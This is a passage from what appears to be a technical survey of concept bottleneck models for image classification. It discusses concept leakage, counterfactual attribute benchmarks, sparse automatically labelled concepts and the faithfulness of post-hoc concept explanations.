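The likely reason is leakage, where a concept's predicted value contains information about the class that the true concept label does not. Suppose a model must tell goldfinches from yellow warblers and its only concept is "yellow belly". Both species have yellow bellies, so the true label is always 1 and can't distinguish them. But the predicted value might be 0.95 for goldfinches and 0.63 for warblers, perhaps because the warblers sit among leaves. The second part can then classify every bird correctly by learning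 to output "goldfinch" above 0.8 and "warbler" below it.

The explanation for both birds would be "yellow belly", although belly color doesn't distinguish the two species. If someone corrected the value of 0.63 to 1 because the bird's belly was obviously yellow, the answer would wrongly change from "warbler" to "goldfinch".

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage in terms of uncertainty:

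leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the class once we know the true concept labels, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty once we also know the predicted values. If goldfinches and warblers are equally common, H(y | c) is one bit and H(y | ĉ, c) is zero, so the leakage is one bit.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed leakage by having knee models predict the grade from one concept at a time. Using a concept's true value gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Using the joint models' output for a single concept gave an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, barely worse than the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts, so that output must have carried much more information than the concept itself. The sequential and independent models had about the same errors as the true values, which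 suggested that leakage came from joint training.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that it also happens without joint training. They trained a network to detect the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using pictures that contained neither, so every concept label was "no". A second network then had to tell from the two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. The labels were useless for this, but the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first network's outputs still varied with differences in shape that help to separate odd digits from even ones.

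In another experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had outputs for only two of them. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, counting ties as half. With true labels for two concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases have exactly one of the two concepts, so a quarter of all comparisons are ties. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two outputs must also have contained information about the third concept.

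Good concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose output for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped it predict "male".

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the warbler example, but it wouldn't prevent all leakage. Ten yes-or-no outputs can still distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of picture, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they carry no information about the picture or the class, and training the model again. Accuracy above chance then indicates leakage. In the paper's tests, an earlier model that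 uses no hand-made concept labels leaked strongly.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth keeping. If a list of concepts lacks "scales", a model limited to that list may fail to recognise reptiles. Letting the missing information through makes the model more accurate, and with suitable training, corrections made by hand can still be effective. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its decisions.

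This is a good argument for the leaky model as a classifier, but a weaker one for its explanations. When the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage makes visible mistakes, while a leaky model hides the missing information under another concept's name. Giving the model an extra, unnamed output and reporting its contribution as a residual would be more honest. But when Mahinpei and colleagues added such an output, it did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the named outputs still leaked.

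### Whether the "wing" output depends on the wing

Margeloiu and colleagues also made maps of the image areas that influenced each concept output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. Maps like these can be wrong, so a better test is to change the attribute in the image and see whether the output changes too.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, with 38,400 artificial pictures of familiar bird species that each have one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator asked for such a bird tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, so the researchers generated two pictures together, one of the blue jay and one of another bird that could naturally have a yellow crown. They forced the two pictures to develop alike at first, then gradually let them diverge.

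The researchers generated 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute, and a program kept the 50 that showed the new attribute most clearly. People then checked a sample for each attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes whose pictures failed too often. This left 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations.

The table gives results for the 17 attributes that the benchmark shares with the usual bottleneck models. The last column is accuracy on real photographs.

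| Model | Detects the new attribute | No longer predicts the old one | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Independent, with labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | – |

The concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. It detected more of the new attributes than any other bottleneck model, but fewer than half.

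Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species. The strongest evidence is that the independent model still predicted the old attribute in 48% of pictures, although it was no longer there. The model's score of 95.9% on real photographs doesn't contradict this, because a model that reproduced the species' usual list of attributes would score the same. Training on the labels of individual photographs, which vary within a species, made the model predict the old attribute less often but didn't help it find the new one.

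The researchers also stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% they take as chance. This comparison is less convincing, because a model that always outputs "no" would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, so the two need to be read together. The average of the two columns is 50% for that model and for a coin toss, 46% for the independent bottleneck, 66% for the concept embedding model and 95% for people. The concept embedding model therefore responds to the changed attribute, but much less than people do.

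Some of the failures may also come from testing models on artificial pictures after training them on photographs. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by using only species that a separate bird classifier always recognised in generated pictures. But the ability to recognise attributes may transfer less well to generated pictures than the ability to recognise species. Generated birds with all their usual attributes would be a good control.

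An experiment by Koh and colleagues is more favourable to bottlenecks. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Together with the *SUB* results, this suggests that the concept outputs depend less on the background than an ordinary classifier does, but often depend on the whole bird instead of the named part.

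### Five concepts instead of a long tail

Labelling thousands of photographs with a hundred concepts is expensive, so later models get their labels automatically. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, asked a language model to list visual features for each class, then searched the pictures for those features with an object detector that accepts text. Any feature the detector found became a concept label, which the network learned to predict.

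The detector's labels have two weaknesses. Judged against CUB's human labels, the detector found 97% of the attributes that were present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong. It also searched each picture only for features on the list for that picture's class, so the labels themselves contain information about the class. If "forked tail" is missing from a species' list, a bird of that species is labeled as not having one, even if the fork is visible.

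The paper's main contribution is a limit on how many concepts the model can use. The number of effective concepts is the average number of nonzero final-layer weights per class, and the researchers set it to five. In the resulting explanation for a bobolink, "black v on the back" received 4.30 points, "black and white striped head" received 1.94, and everything else received 0.38.

Earlier models used many more concepts. For one bird, the five largest contributions in a model called label-free CBM totaled 7.10 points, and the remaining concepts added 4.22. Four of the five were about something absent, such as "NOT a black and white color scheme". When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species, 49% of label-free CBM's decisions changed, as did 81% and 98% of the decisions of two other models, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's. The top five concepts from an earlier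 model would therefore often fail to explain its answer.

The earlier, label-free model also did badly when its final layer was fitted with the limit in place, which is a less harsh test than removing weights from a finished model. With a limit of five concepts per species, it classified 53.5% of birds correctly. With limits between 10 and 30, it averaged about 72%. VLG-CBM stayed at about 76% at all of these limits.

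The long tail helps even if the concepts in it mean nothing. Suppose a layer has d activations and we replace them with k random mixtures, each with a concept's name attached. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of these mixtures can approximate any weighted sum of the original activations, with an expected squared error of at most

λₘₐₓ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

when k is smaller than d. Here w is the original list of weights and λₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The limit shrinks as k grows, and the error is zero once k reaches d. A high accuracy with hundreds of concepts is thus no evidence that the names are right.

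Limiting the number of concepts makes this trick harder but doesn't prevent it. With five random concepts per species, the bird classifier was still right 68.9% of the time, well ahead of the label-free model. Its underlying network had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, which probably explains why so few random concepts were enough. With CLIP as the underlying network, random concepts reached only 25.4%, while VLG-CBM reached 60.4%.

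### Discovered features with automatic names

A list of concepts written in advance may leave out things that the network can see. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, start from the network's own features instead. Their model, PCBM-ReD, works as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder finds features in CLIP's image embeddings.
2. A model that accepts images describes the 20 pictures that activate each feature most strongly, and a language model suggests ten names based on the descriptions.
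3. The language model rates the names from 1 to 10 for how visible and useful they are. Only names that score above 6 remain.
4. A selection procedure picks the names whose CLIP text embeddings can best rebuild the image embeddings when added together.
5. For each picture, the model rebuilds the image embedding as a weighted sum of these text embeddings, discards what is left over, and predicts the class from the result.

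The second step has the same feature-naming problem. Klotz and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can split one concept across several features or merge several concepts into one feature, and a language model will suggest names either way. Some of the published explanations look doubtful. "An animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the top three concepts for both a cockerel and a Tibetan terrier, and the terrier's top three also include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

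Even a good name for a feature doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because the final model uses the text embeddings of the names instead of the autoencoder's features. The weight of one name also depends on which others are available, just as the sofa's contribution to "living room" depended on whether "table" was on the list.

The explanations are also far from complete. They show three concepts per picture, but the search for how many to use starts at 650. This version of CLIP has embeddings of 768 numbers, so by the formula above, even 650 random directions would reduce the limit on the error by about 85%. Fewer concepts can work. On three of the tasks, accuracy was nearly as high with 300 concepts in total and still reasonable with 50.

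In a survey, 39 volunteers generally rated PCBM-ReD's concepts as more visible, more accurate and more clearly connected to the answer than an earlier model's, although the earlier model did better for food. The volunteers had no way to judge whether the top three concepts had determined the answer.

### Whose decisions the model explains

Deciding through named concepts now reduces a classifier's accuracy only slightly. The rows of this table use different underlying networks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

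| Model | Task | Through concepts | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Bird species | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| VLG-CBM, five concepts per class | Bird species | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| PCBM-ReD | Bird species | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| PCBM-ReD | Average of 11 tasks | 87.0% | 87.4% |

A concept bottleneck model explains its own decisions. VLG-CBM and PCBM-ReD keep most of an existing network but replace its last step, so their explanations apply to the original network only where both models give the same answer for the same reasons.

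Two networks can have similar accuracy and still give different answers. If VLG-CBM and the ordinary bird network never misclassified the same photograph, they would disagree on 47.5% of all the photographs.

Even perfect agreement between the two models doesn't show that they decide for the same reasons. Suppose the original model's score for a class is 2x₁ + x₂, and we define two meaningless "concepts", p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂. The sum 1.5p + 0.5q equals 2x₁ + x₂ for every picture. If we named p "beak" and q "stripes", a new model using this sum would match the original exactly, but its explanations would be nonsense. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for random concepts in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, assuming among other things that there are enough concepts to recover the original activations.

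They also identify two ways concepts go wrong in practice. If the concepts come from a separate collection of pictures, "striped" may look different there than it does on birds. A simple warning sign is that a classifier can easily tell those pictures from the bird pictures. If the labels come from a vision-language model, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, which can cancel out. For instance, if the model always labels sky and clouds together, the network learns to treat them as one concept.

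Editing the picture is a way to compare what the original network and the bottleneck model base their decisions on. If removing a bird's red shoulder lowers both models' scores for "red-winged blackbird" by about the same amount, they probably use the shoulder in a similar way. Changing the bottleneck's value for "red shoulder" by hand can't show this, because it doesn't affect the original network.
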